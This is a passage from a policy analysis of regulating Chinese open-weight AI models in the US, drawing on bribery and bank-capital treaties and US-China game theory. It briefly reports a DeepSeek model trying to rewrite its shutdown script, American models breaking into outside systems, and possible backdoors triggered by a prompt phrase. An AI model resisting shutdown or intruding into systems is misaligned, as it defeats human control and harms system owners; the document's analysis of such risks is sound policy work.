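The Kaspersky approach is poorly suited to open weights. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so Kaspersky's American customers had little use for the product once the company had to stop updating it. A downloaded model keeps working just as well without updates, even if newer models overtake it.

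The law also makes downloads harder to restrict. The department's power rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company that wanted to keep using a Chinese model would raise the same exception, although a file of model weights is more like a machine than a film or a newspaper. The 2019 order also requires some foreign interest in the transaction, and the company could argue that the Chinese developer no longer has any interest in a copy it downloaded for free. However, the developer's copyright might be enough to meet that requirement.

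Congress could avoid these problems by passing a statute like its 2024 TikTok law, which prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025, which shows that a duty on intermediaries can work within hours. They restored it the next month after the Justice Department gave them assurances, and Trump postponed enforcement for the rest of the year. If enforcement depends on one official's willingness to punish American hosts, a mandate gives those hosts' competitors little security.

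The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law mainly because the app could give China data on 170 million Americans. An open-weight model on an American server need not send anything to China, so the government would need a different reason to restrict it. It could argue that a developer might train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase, or that the model is too good at hacking. Either reason could be sound, but the second also applies to equally capable American open-weight models, and a ban on Chinese models would leave those available.

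A ban based on nationality also gives Chinese developers no reason to make their models safer. Under a market-access condition, the precautions that Moonshot and DeepSeek already take voluntarily could win them American customers. A legislator who mainly wants safer models should therefore prefer the condition, though one mainly worried about espionage could reasonably prefer the ban.

### When an American company runs the weights

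Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its cloud service in January 2025. Customers sent their questions to a Microsoft server and paid Microsoft. This is easier for a regulator than dealing with DeepSeek directly, because Microsoft has American offices and revenue and cannot ignore a court order. But American model developers still face competition from Chinese models despite the government-device bans, since a bank can use a Chinese model without any contact with China.

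A ban on Chinese models would have to define which models count as Chinese. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese political censorship. Most of the model was still DeepSeek's work, but Perplexity was responsible for the result. A ban on every model derived from a Chinese one would cover many American products, while a ban on only unmodified weights could be avoided with a few hours of retraining. A safety duty on whoever offers the model would apply equally to R1 and R1 1776, without requiring regulators to decide whether either is Chinese.

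Such a duty could begin with a rule that a company may not sell access to a model above a set capability level until an approved evaluator has tested it. The regulator could publish a hash of each approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A host would then check that its own copy has the same hash. However, hosts often compress models to run them more cheaply, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The regulator would have to approve common compression methods too, or hosts would need new tests each time they compressed a model.

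The cost depends on how many companies pay for the same test. Assume that testing a Chinese model costs $20 million and that American hosts process 100 trillion tokens with it in a year.

| Arrangement | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| One test, which all hosts share | $0.20 |
| Ten hosts each pay for their own test | $2.00 |
| One shared test, but hosts process only 2 trillion tokens | $10.00 |

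DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens in the summer, so adding 20 cents would hardly affect its appeal. Adding $2 would remove much of its price advantage over some American models, and adding $10 would drive a little-used model off the market. A shared test would therefore come much closer to equal treatment than separate tests. Congress might also have the government pay for the test, but then Chinese developers would be tested for free while American developers paid for their own tests.

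Besides checking a model's file, hosts can oversee the model while it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models, and finds that cloud companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. Some of the research it reviews proposes that companies renting out computing power verify their customers' identities, keep records and help enforce the rules, much as banks do against money laundering. This would be harder for a service that answers millions of automated requests than for one that rents a few customers enough chips for a training run. Monitoring every request would also intrude on customers' privacy.

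Ansari finds that controls outside an open-weight model can survive retraining. A user who retrains the model can remove its built-in refusals, but not a filter that the host runs separately. The DeepSeek model that Concordia AI tested tried to rewrite its shutdown script far less often with its provider's safeguards. American hosts could be required to supply comparable safeguards for every Chinese model they offer.

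These limits are weakest against customers who run the model without a host. The largest models are inconvenient to run this way. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, and running it at a useful speed requires a server with several expensive AI chips. Most small businesses would rather pay a host, but a large bank can afford its own server, and a criminal group can rent one under a false name. Smaller models, including some trained to imitate larger ones, can run on a laptop.

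Congress could extend the duty to deployers, the organisations that use a model in their own products or work. The Ohio hospital would then have to show that its private copy of a Chinese model had passed the same tests as a commercial service. Inspectors would have trouble finding every copy, but hospitals and banks already answer to regulators and have reasons to keep proper records. The duty would constrain a criminal group much less, and Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself.

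Protecting American developers' sales is therefore easier than preventing misuse. If regulated hosts and deployers account for 90% of American spending on Chinese models, the law would remove most of the commercial advantage that Chinese developers gain by skipping tests. But the remaining 10% could include nearly everyone who wants a model without safeguards, so the law might not prevent an attack.

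### Sales in third countries

None of these measures protects an American developer's sales to foreign customers such as the bank in Brazil, and an American ban may make Chinese companies compete harder for those customers. If a provider sells only outside the United States, American regulators have no domestic customer to fine and no licence to revoke.

A hypothetical American developer has $6 billion in sales at home and $4 billion abroad. Under a strict mandate that bound only American companies, it would lose 10% of each, or $1 billion in total. If duties on hosts and deployers saved 80% of the home sales at risk, the loss would fall to $520 million. Perfect enforcement at home would reduce it only to $400 million, all of it abroad. A company with most of its customers abroad would still suffer most of its losses even under an excellent import condition.

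The United States could try to protect some foreign sales through its cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have roughly 60% of the world market for cloud infrastructure, and Congress could require them to apply the same tests to models in their data centres abroad. A Brazilian bank using Amazon's São Paulo data centre would then have only tested models available there. This would extend American law further than an ordinary import condition, because it would govern a Brazilian customer's use of a Chinese model in Brazil.

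The bank could move to Alibaba's cloud or a Brazilian one, or run the weights itself. American companies would then lose the hosting business as well as the model sale. Foreign governments that already worry about Washington switching off American models would have another reason to prefer suppliers outside its control. The approach might work for a cheap test that most customers wanted anyway, but a six-month delay would give them a strong reason to leave.

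Brazil could remove most of these difficulties by requiring the same tests itself. American and Chinese sellers would then face the same duty when they competed for the bank's business, whichever cloud it used. Governments could also recognise one another's tests, so that developers would not have to repeat them in every market. According to Ansari, no country can build shared certification and mutual recognition alone.

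## How national rules on bribery and bank capital became international agreements

Congress cannot write other countries' safety rules, so it needs their governments to agree to matching ones. The United States has faced this problem before. In 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, and in 1983 it told regulators to set minimum capital levels for American banks. Both times the companies complained that foreign competitors had no such rule, and the government eventually won an agreement that covered most of those competitors. The agreement on bank capital took five years and the one on bribery took 20.

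### A crime for Americans only

The bribery law followed a scandal. Investigators tracing illegal campaign money after Watergate found that many companies had used secret funds to pay foreign politicians. The aircraft maker Lockheed reportedly paid $1 million to Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands, who then gave up his official functions. Japanese prosecutors arrested a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, over payments from Lockheed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)*, officials argued that the revelations had damaged American foreign policy and public trust in companies.

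The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 forbids paying foreign officials to win or keep business. It also requires companies that sell securities in the United States to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls, so that bribes are harder to hide. No other country had a comparable law at the time. *Toward an Interest Group Theory* (2019) notes that many people then saw foreign bribes as "an ordinary cost of doing business abroad", and Germany let companies deduct them from their taxable income.

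Exporters soon complained about the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed 250 companies for its report *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981). More than 30% of those that replied said they had lost business overseas because of the law, and about 55% said complying cost more than it was worth. But the GAO had no figures to check these answers against, and the companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

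The Justice Department gave the House of Representatives contrary evidence from 54 investigations of alleged bribes paid after the Act passed. It could identify the competing bidders in 35 of them. Multinational Monitor's *U.S. Companies Outbribe Each Other Overseas* (1982) concluded that the rival was often another American company. In such cases the United States needed no treaty to protect an honest bidder, because it could prosecute the American rival that paid the bribe. The same was true of Fable in the summer of 2026, when most of the competitive pressure came from other American developers.

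Exporters could ask Congress to weaken the Act or to bind their rivals. A 1981 Senate bill, reprinted in *Appendix II* (1982), would have weakened the Act and declared that the problem "demands an international approach". The House did not pass it. In 1988 Congress included a milder version in a trade law, which exempted small payments that speed up routine services, narrowed companies' liability for bribes paid by their agents, and called on the president to negotiate an agreement with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

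### How much business the Act cost

The main evidence that exporters were right comes from the economist James Hines's *Forbidden Payment* (1995), which compared American business in bribe-prone countries before and after 1977. American activity fell sharply on all four indicators he used: direct investment, the amount of capital per worker in that investment, joint ventures and aircraft exports. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without making bribery much less important, which would mean nearly complete leakage.

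Wei (1997), in *How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?*, studied investment from 14 countries in 45 others in 1990 and 1991 and reached a different result. Corruption deterred American investors, but not clearly more than it deterred the average OECD investor, although only the Americans risked prosecution at home.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Wei compared countries at a single point in time, so he could not tell whether American investors had been unusually tolerant of corruption before 1977 and had since become like other investors. Hines compared the two periods, but anything else that drove American companies out of those countries after 1977 would look like an effect of the Act. Enforcement was very light. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, count only 53 successful prosecutions from 1977 to 2004, about two a year.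 If the Act caused the fall that Hines measured, it did so mostly through companies' fear of being caught. The loss was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### The 1997 convention

Other rich countries resisted a treaty for most of two decades because the American rule benefited their exporters. Their resistance weakened in the 1990s, when corruption scandals in Europe made it embarrassing to defend bribes abroad and Western governments had less reason to tolerate corrupt allies after the Cold War. American companies now had a strong interest in a treaty and lobbied for one.

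OECD members and several other countries signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997. Each promised to make foreign bribery a crime and an extraditable offence, and to help other members' investigations. The convention would take effect only when it had been ratified by five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten countries' combined exports. This protected governments that ratified early from having their exporters bound while most rivals were not. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, report that the original signatories accounted for 63.9% of world exports and 85.1% of overseas direct investment. The convention now has 47 members, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026).

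Signing the agreement did not guarantee that a country would prosecute bribery, so members review one another's laws and enforcement. The country under review cannot alone block a critical report. A third phase of reviews, which began in 2010, was more demanding and concentrated on enforcement. Members brought 259 foreign bribery cases in the five years before the third phase began and 641 in the five years after, according to *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026).

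In 1998 Congress also extended the American law to any foreign company or person who takes a step towards a bribe while on American territory. The law had covered foreign companies with shares on American exchanges since 1977, but almost none faced prosecution until the mid-2000s. By 2017, American authorities had taken action against 101 foreign companies and 236 American ones. In 2008 the German engineering group Siemens, whose shares traded in New York, paid American authorities $800 million after an investigation in which German prosecutors cooperated.

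Christensen and colleagues found that nearly all of the foreign companies came from countries that had ratified the convention. The United States had claimed authority over conduct abroad for decades, but it could seldom use that authority without help from the company's own government. An American law covering Chinese AI developers could have the same weakness, because prosecutors would need evidence and witnesses in Hangzhou.

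Christensen and colleagues also tested whether this enforcement made competition fairer. After the mid-2000s, investment from OECD countries in highly corrupt countries fell by about 2.9%, and investment from other OECD members fell at least as much as investment from the United States. Foreign companies with an American share listing or American operations cut capital spending in those countries by about 16% more than similar companies outside American jurisdiction. Competition among rich countries therefore did become fairer.

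### Whether the bribes moved elsewhere

A company outside the convention may gain when its competitors stop bribing. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) explain how in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, using a model in which companies decide whether to enter a foreign market and whether to bribe their way in.

Suppose six companies share a market's $12 million in profit equally, earning $2 million each. Another company could bribe its way in for $2.2 million in total, but as the seventh company it would earn only $1.7 million, so it stays out. Then a treaty makes bribery too risky for two of the six, and they leave. The outsider would now be the fifth company and earn $2.4 million, so it pays the bribe. The more effectively the treaty deters the companies it covers, the more attractive bribery becomes to the others. In the model, companies under the treaty can also pay a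 local subcontractor to bribe for them.

The evidence comes from Vietnam, which receives investment from convention members such as Japan and South Korea and from non-members such as China, Taiwan and Singapore. Chapman and colleagues used yearly surveys from 2010 to 2017, each covering more than 1,500 foreign investors, according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*. After the stricter reviews began in 2010, a smaller share of new companies and capital came from countries that enforced the convention. Crippa and colleagues recount that companies from those countries were also more likely to hide bribes behind Vietnamese subcontractors.

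The figures on bribery itself come from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, Jensen and Malesky. Managers who feared prosecution at home would be the most likely to lie if asked directly whether they had paid bribes, so the researchers used an indirect method. They showed half the companies a list of three harmless steps a firm might take to get a business licence, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list plus an "informal charge" to speed things up. Managers gave only the number of steps they had taken, so nobody could tell who had paid. The average was 1.629 for the short list and 1.882 for the long one, a difference that implies about 25% of the companies had paid a bribe.

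| Share of companies paying a bribe to register | Convention members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Entered Vietnam before 2010 | 30% | 21% |
| Entered from 2010 on | 22% | 27% |

About 59% of foreign investors in Vietnam came from member countries. For every 100 investors, the number paying bribes therefore fell by 4.7 among members and rose by 2.5 among non-members, a leakage rate of roughly 50%. When Jensen and Malesky adjust for industry, company size and similar differences, bribery falls by only about five percentage points among members and rises by 14 among non-members, which raises the leakage rate to about 200%.

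Both rates assume that the convention caused the whole rise among non-members. Many observers thought corruption was growing in Vietnam after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. If they were right, non-members would have increased their bribery even without the convention, and the convention stopped its members from doing the same. A survey of one country can't show which explanation is correct.

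Crippa and colleagues therefore collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery worldwide from 2000 to 2019. A country that prosecutes its own companies vigorously would look more corrupt in such data, so they kept only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the company's home country. They then estimated how strongly companies under the stricter reviews competed with others in each foreign market, based on how similar their countries' exports were and how much of the market each country supplied.

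The gap between the two groups widened most where they compete most, as expected if bribes move because of competition. The table gives cases per pair of countries per year. The numbers are tiny because most pairs had no cases.

| Competition with companies not under the stricter reviews | Widening of the gap | Fall among reviewed companies | Implied rise among the others | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
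| Lowest third of markets | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0% |
| Middle third | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 43% |
| Highest third | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 186% |

The leakage rates depend on the large assumption that the reviewed companies cut their bribes by the same amount everywhere. If they cut more where competition was fierce, perhaps because they had been paying more bribes there, less of the widening is leakage. The 186% figure is less convincing than the pattern across markets, and it doesn't show that non-members won that much more business. Christensen and colleagues found that extra investment from countries outside the OECD did not make up for the fall in investment from its members.

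American and Chinese AI developers sell close substitutes to the same customers in countries such as Brazil, so the AI market under an agreement without China would resemble the highest third of markets more than the lowest. An agreement among America's allies could still relieve much of the competitive pressure where Chinese models are a poor substitute, for example in work that depends on the best model.

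### China's absence and the American pause

China has never joined the convention. It made bribing foreign officials for commercial gain a crime in 2011, but public prosecutions under that law have been extremely rare, and it doesn't submit its enforcement to the convention's reviews. American prosecutors can occasionally charge people who bribe on behalf of Chinese interests. In 2018, a New York jury convicted Patrick Ho, a former Hong Kong official whose organisation was financed by a Chinese energy company, of bribing officials in Chad and Uganda. Some of the money had passed through New York banks. The prosecution depended on that American link, so a Chinese company that keeps its people and payments out of the United States faces much less risk of being prosecuted.

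On 10 February 2025, *Executive Order 14209* (Trump, 2025) ordered a pause in enforcing the Act. The ABA Journal's *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law* reports that the attorney general had 180 days to write new guidelines and could extend that by another 180. In a statement quoted by Legal Dive, the White House argued that American companies were barred from practices common among their competitors, "creating an uneven playing field". Exporters had been making the same argument since before 1981, but by 2025 most of their rivals from rich countries faced a similar law.

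The pause did not repeal the Act, and new guidelines in June 2025 allowed prosecutors to open cases again. Prosecutors were to consider whether an identifiable American company had lost business because of a bribe. Britain, France and Switzerland had meanwhile announced a joint task force against bribery, so an American company with a British subsidiary still risked prosecution in London. Crippa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to the White House's and want more countries to join the convention, with serious enforcement in all of them. Their evidence of leakage supports the American complaint as far as it concerns China, but it gives no reason to stop prosecuting companies from member countries when those companies bribe to beat American ones.

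### From Mexico's debts to a rule for Japanese banks

Bank capital is roughly the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors and lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but owners expect a higher return than lenders do. If owners want 15% and lenders want 7%, a bank that must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans pays 32 cents a year more per $100 than a bank that holds $4. That is a serious disadvantage in competing to lend to a large company, where the winning bank may earn less than 50 cents per $100.

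In August 1982, Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts. Large American banks had lent more than their entire capital to developing countries. The US government wanted Congress to give the International Monetary Fund more money to contain the crisis, but many legislators saw this as a rescue for careless banks. Congress agreed but attached the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which required regulators to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. On bribery, Congress made a similar international request only 11 years after passing its domestic law.

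American banks complained mainly about Japan. Japanese banks had taken more than a third of international lending in the 1980s, and many held very little capital by American standards. A committee of regulators from the main financial countries was already discussing capital in Basel, Switzerland, but was making slow progress.

In January 1987, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on a common capital standard. New York and London were the two most important centres of international banking, and foreign banks needed permission to expand in both. Japanese banks might therefore have to meet the standard to do business there, even if Japan did not adopt it. Japan began to negotiate seriously, and by December the Basel Committee had published a proposal. The central banks of its member countries approved the Basel Accord in July 1988, with full compliance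 due by the end of 1992.

### One bank's ratio

The accord requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its assets, with each asset weighted by its risk. At least half of that capital must be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. A hypothetical Japanese bank with $100 billion in assets might have calculated its requirement as follows.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
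|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds of OECD countries | $10 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| Home mortgages | $20 billion | 50% | $10 billion |
| Loans to companies | $60 billion | 100% | $60 billion |
| **Total** | **$100 billion** | | **$72 billion** |

The bank needs 8% of $72 billion, or $5.76 billion. Suppose it has $3.2 billion of core capital and owns shares in other companies that are worth $6 billion more than it paid for them. Japan had won a concession that let banks count 45% of such gains, which adds $2.7 billion here. The total is $5.9 billion, or 8.2%, so the bank passes.

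If share prices then fall and the gain shrinks to $3 billion, the bank can count only $1.35 billion of it, and its ratio drops to 6.3%. To return to 8%, it must raise about $1.2 billion or cut its company lending by about $15 billion. The concession had made the accord easy for many Japanese banks to meet while share prices were high, but they faced this choice after the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.

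### A shared need or a bill for Japan

Economists often explain international agreements by saying that every party gains from them. On this account, every regulator wanted safer banks after the debt crisis, but each feared that raising capital requirements on its own would send business abroad. A common rule solved this problem for all of them, just as a mandate that bound all competitors equally would for AI companies that want to be careful.

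Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this explanation. They argue that American politicians needed to satisfy both voters who wanted stricter regulation and banks that didn't want to lose business, and did so by shifting part of the cost to foreign banks. Japan agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to rule out keeping the existing arrangement.

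Removing the old arrangement mattered because it left Japan with a worse alternative to the accord. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the old arrangement was worth 10 to Japan, the accord 7, and restricted access to New York and London 4. Japan would reject the accord as long as it could keep the old arrangement. Once the American and British regulators had made that impossible, Japan had to choose between 7 and 4, and it signed. It would then look like a willing partner even though the accord had made it worse off.

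The timing supports Oatley and Nabors, since years of discussion had achieved little before the agreement with Britain, and a deal followed within a year. But Japan's finance ministry had begun to raise its own capital requirements in 1986, so it probably saw some value in safer banks. Japan could have had both motives, with the threat determining how soon it moved and who paid.

At first, investors apparently didn't expect the accord to hurt Japanese banks, even if it was meant to take away their cost advantage. The finance scholar John Wagster studied bank share prices around 19 events leading to the accord and reported in 1996 that shareholders of Japanese banks had gained about 32%, while those of banks in other countries had no significant gain or loss. Tokyo's stock market boom makes the Japanese gain hard to interpret, however.

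The legal scholars Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara argued in 1994 that a common capital ratio could not equalize competition by itself, because countries also differed in accounting, taxes and their readiness to rescue failing banks. Depositors who expect a government rescue don't demand higher interest from a weak bank. Japanese banks did cut back foreign lending in the 1990s, but the crash at home would have forced many of them to do so anyway.

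A common AI test would have the same difficulty if some countries' testers tried less hard than others.

### Waiting for one another over Basel III

The Basel standards have no force until each country writes them into its own law, so the original worry about foreign rivals can return. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee agreed on much stricter rules, known as Basel III, and completed them in 2017. American regulators proposed their version of the final part in July 2023, which would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. After intense lobbying, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said in September 2024 that he wanted a much smaller increase, and regulators never adopted the original proposal.

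European banks then objected to going first. The European Union applied most of the final rules in January 2025 but postponed those for banks' trading business to 2026, and later to 2027, because the United States had not acted. Britain also delayed its version to 2027, although all of these governments had agreed to the rules.

China, which joined the Basel committee in 2009, put its version of the final rules into force in January 2024, ahead of all three. Its banks wanted foreign regulators and investors to trust them, and its officials had a seat on the committee that wrote the rules. China evidently accepts some international standards that bind its companies, and sometimes adopts them before the United States does.

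### What moved the holdouts, and what Washington has over China

Lobbying by American companies helped in both cases, because companies that had to obey a rule at home wanted their competitors to obey it too. A national AI mandate might similarly lead American developers to support an international one. But companies can also lobby for repeal, as exporters did with the bribery law in the early 1980s. That law survived partly because few legislators wanted to appear to support bribery. A testing requirement would lack that protection if voters came to see it as red tape that helped China.

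The strongest pressure on countries that resisted common bank capital rules was the threat of losing access to markets their banks needed. A Japanese bank could hardly run an international business without New York and London. Chinese AI developers earn little from American customers and can sell in Asia, Africa and Latin America without American permission, so they would lose much less from being excluded from the United States than a Tokyo bank would have in 1987.

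Advanced chips are a better comparison. Chinese developers want more of them, and the United States shares influence over the supply with Taiwan, which makes the best chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. These partners are as important as Britain was in 1987. However, a threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Washington already restricts chips for military and commercial reasons, and if Beijing believes the restrictions will stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by adopting a safety rule. To use chips as the central banks used access, Washington would have to offer more of them in return for verified limits on Chinese developers, which would also speed up the developers it is trying to restrain. Beijing's effort to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it might value even this offer less than American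 officials assume.

Scandal contributed more to the bribery convention than to the Basel Accord, but governments cannot create a scandal when they need one. The summer's incidents, in which American models broke into outside systems, may have had some of the same effect, since fear of losing control of AI is one reason for China's planned safety legislation. A serious accident in China would probably influence Beijing more than American pressure could, but only after the harm had occurred.

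Regulators must also be able to check whether others comply. Banks were the easiest case, because they publish audited accounts and supervisors can recalculate their capital ratios. Bribes are secret, but investigators can trace payments and question witnesses, and losing bidders may complain. American testers can examine a Chinese company's open-weight models, but not the models it keeps for its own research or how it trains the next one. A common rule on testing released models would therefore be fairly easy to check, whereas a common limit on training would require inspections or reliable records of where chips are and how they are used.

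In both cases, the United States had the advantage of negotiating with Japan, Germany and France, allies that relied on its military protection. It lacks that advantage with China on AI. Nobody in Tokyo thought the capital ratio was a plan to keep Japan militarily weak, but China's commerce ministry reacted to Amodei's proposal largely as if it were a plan to do the same to China.

There is also less time to reach an agreement on AI. Banks could operate under stricter American rules for the five years it took to reach the capital accord, and exporters survived two decades under the bribery law. Disclosure rules and short tests for AI could stay in place through negotiations that long, but a rule that halved the pace of American development could not, because the United States would lose its lead in little more than a year.

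## Talks between the United States and China, and proposals for a binding agreement

On the markets-bind account, competition does more than corporate law to keep AI companies from holding back. If that is right, a mandate fully relieves the pressure only when it covers every serious competitor, including Chinese developers at the frontier, and that would take an international rule. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and opened a new dialogue in 2026, but nothing the two governments have announced so far requires a developer in either country to test, delay or limit a model.

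An international rule is harder to reach than this argument suggests, because companies compete for customers, while governments also compete for military power. A deal that suited both OpenAI and Alibaba might still alarm the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army. Whether a government would keep such a deal depends on what it expects to gain if it alone breaks the deal and what it fears losing if only the other side does.

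### The same choice as two different games

Suppose each country can either hold back its frontier developers or let them race. The scores are invented, and higher is better. If both hold back, each scores 10. A country that races alone gains 4 from its advantage, while the country it leaves behind loses 6. Each country that races also lowers both countries' scores, because a system that escapes its developer in one country can do harm in the other. The table gives the scores when this harm takes 2 points from each country and when it takes 5.

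| | Danger costs 2 | Danger costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | Racer 12, other 2 | Racer 9, other −1 |
| Both race | 6 each | 0 each |

When the danger reduces scores by 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States scores 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 6 by racing and 2 by holding back. The United States does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China, so both race and score 6 when they could have scored 10 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each country would gain by breaking its own.

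When the penalty for danger is 5, the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other also holds back. If China holds back, the United States scores 10 by doing the same and 9 by racing. If China races, the United States does slightly better by racing too (0 against −1). Its best choice therefore depends on how far it trusts China. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. At 60%, holding back scores 5.6 on average and racing scores 5.4.

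Diplomatic statements are poor evidence of which game the two governments are playing. In both games each country wants the other to hold back, so a leader who calls for restraint might intend to hold back too or might hope to race alone. A government's treatment of its own developers is better evidence, and it suggests that neither government is very willing to hold back. China's rules exempt models that companies use only internally, and the White House's arrangements with American companies are voluntary.

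### What changes a country's best choice

| Situation | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Danger costs 2 | Race | Race |
| Danger costs 5 | Hold back | Race |
| Danger costs 7 | Hold back | Hold back |
| Danger costs 2, and the country has a large lead | Hold back | Hold back |
| Danger costs 2, and a country that races alone pays a penalty of 3 | Hold back | Race |

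If the danger is great enough, a government is better off holding back even if the other does not. But the two governments may disagree about how great the danger is, and concern on one side is not enough to prevent a race. If Beijing rates the danger at 5 and Washington rates it at 2, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race as well.

A country with a large lead has less to gain by extending it and less to lose if a rival partly catches up. Suppose the gain and the loss both fall to 1 for the United States. It then scores 7 if it holds back while China races, and 6 if it races too. A national mandate would be in its interest even without a treaty, although it would score 10 if China joined. But the lead shrinks while the restraint continues. Once falling behind would hurt the United States more than the danger does, its best choice is to race again.

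ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". That view of the stakes makes restraint harder to justify. If winning brings a gain of 50 and losing brings a loss of 50, restraint would be the better choice only if the danger exceeded 50. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but worried about losing the American edge.

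A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If other countries impose a penalty of 3 on any country that races alone, its score falls from 12 to 9, below the 10 it would get from mutual restraint. The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the expected penalty is 1.5 and the cheater averages 10.5, which is again more than restraint would give it. With these numbers, inspectors must catch more than two-thirds of cheating to deter it.

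### What Washington and Beijing announced

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, with Trump beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

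On the day of the summit between Trump and Xi, China's commerce ministry announced the first round of the new AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had held talks in New York earlier that week, and Bessent had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. By the end of the visit, both sides had agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for such incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

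On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

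Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military understanding.

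| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of methods | Absent from the list of September outcomes |
| Military decisions | Agreement that humans must be involved | Xi's general call for human control of AI |

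None of this is binding. The September commitments appear in a White House fact sheet and in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

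Trump shifted his position slightly in Shenzhen. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he again opposed global rules that could stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had set a similar limit in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

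The incident channel could still be useful if, for example, a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that began attacking American hospitals. A quick warning might help defenders and persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack. But the channel would not change any company's release date. Sharing test methods could do more for an eventual rule, because regulators can't accept one another's results until they know how the tests work. But the White House's release review relies on classified tests of hacking ability, which the NSA is very unlikely to show to Chinese officials.

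### Four ways the competition between regulators could end

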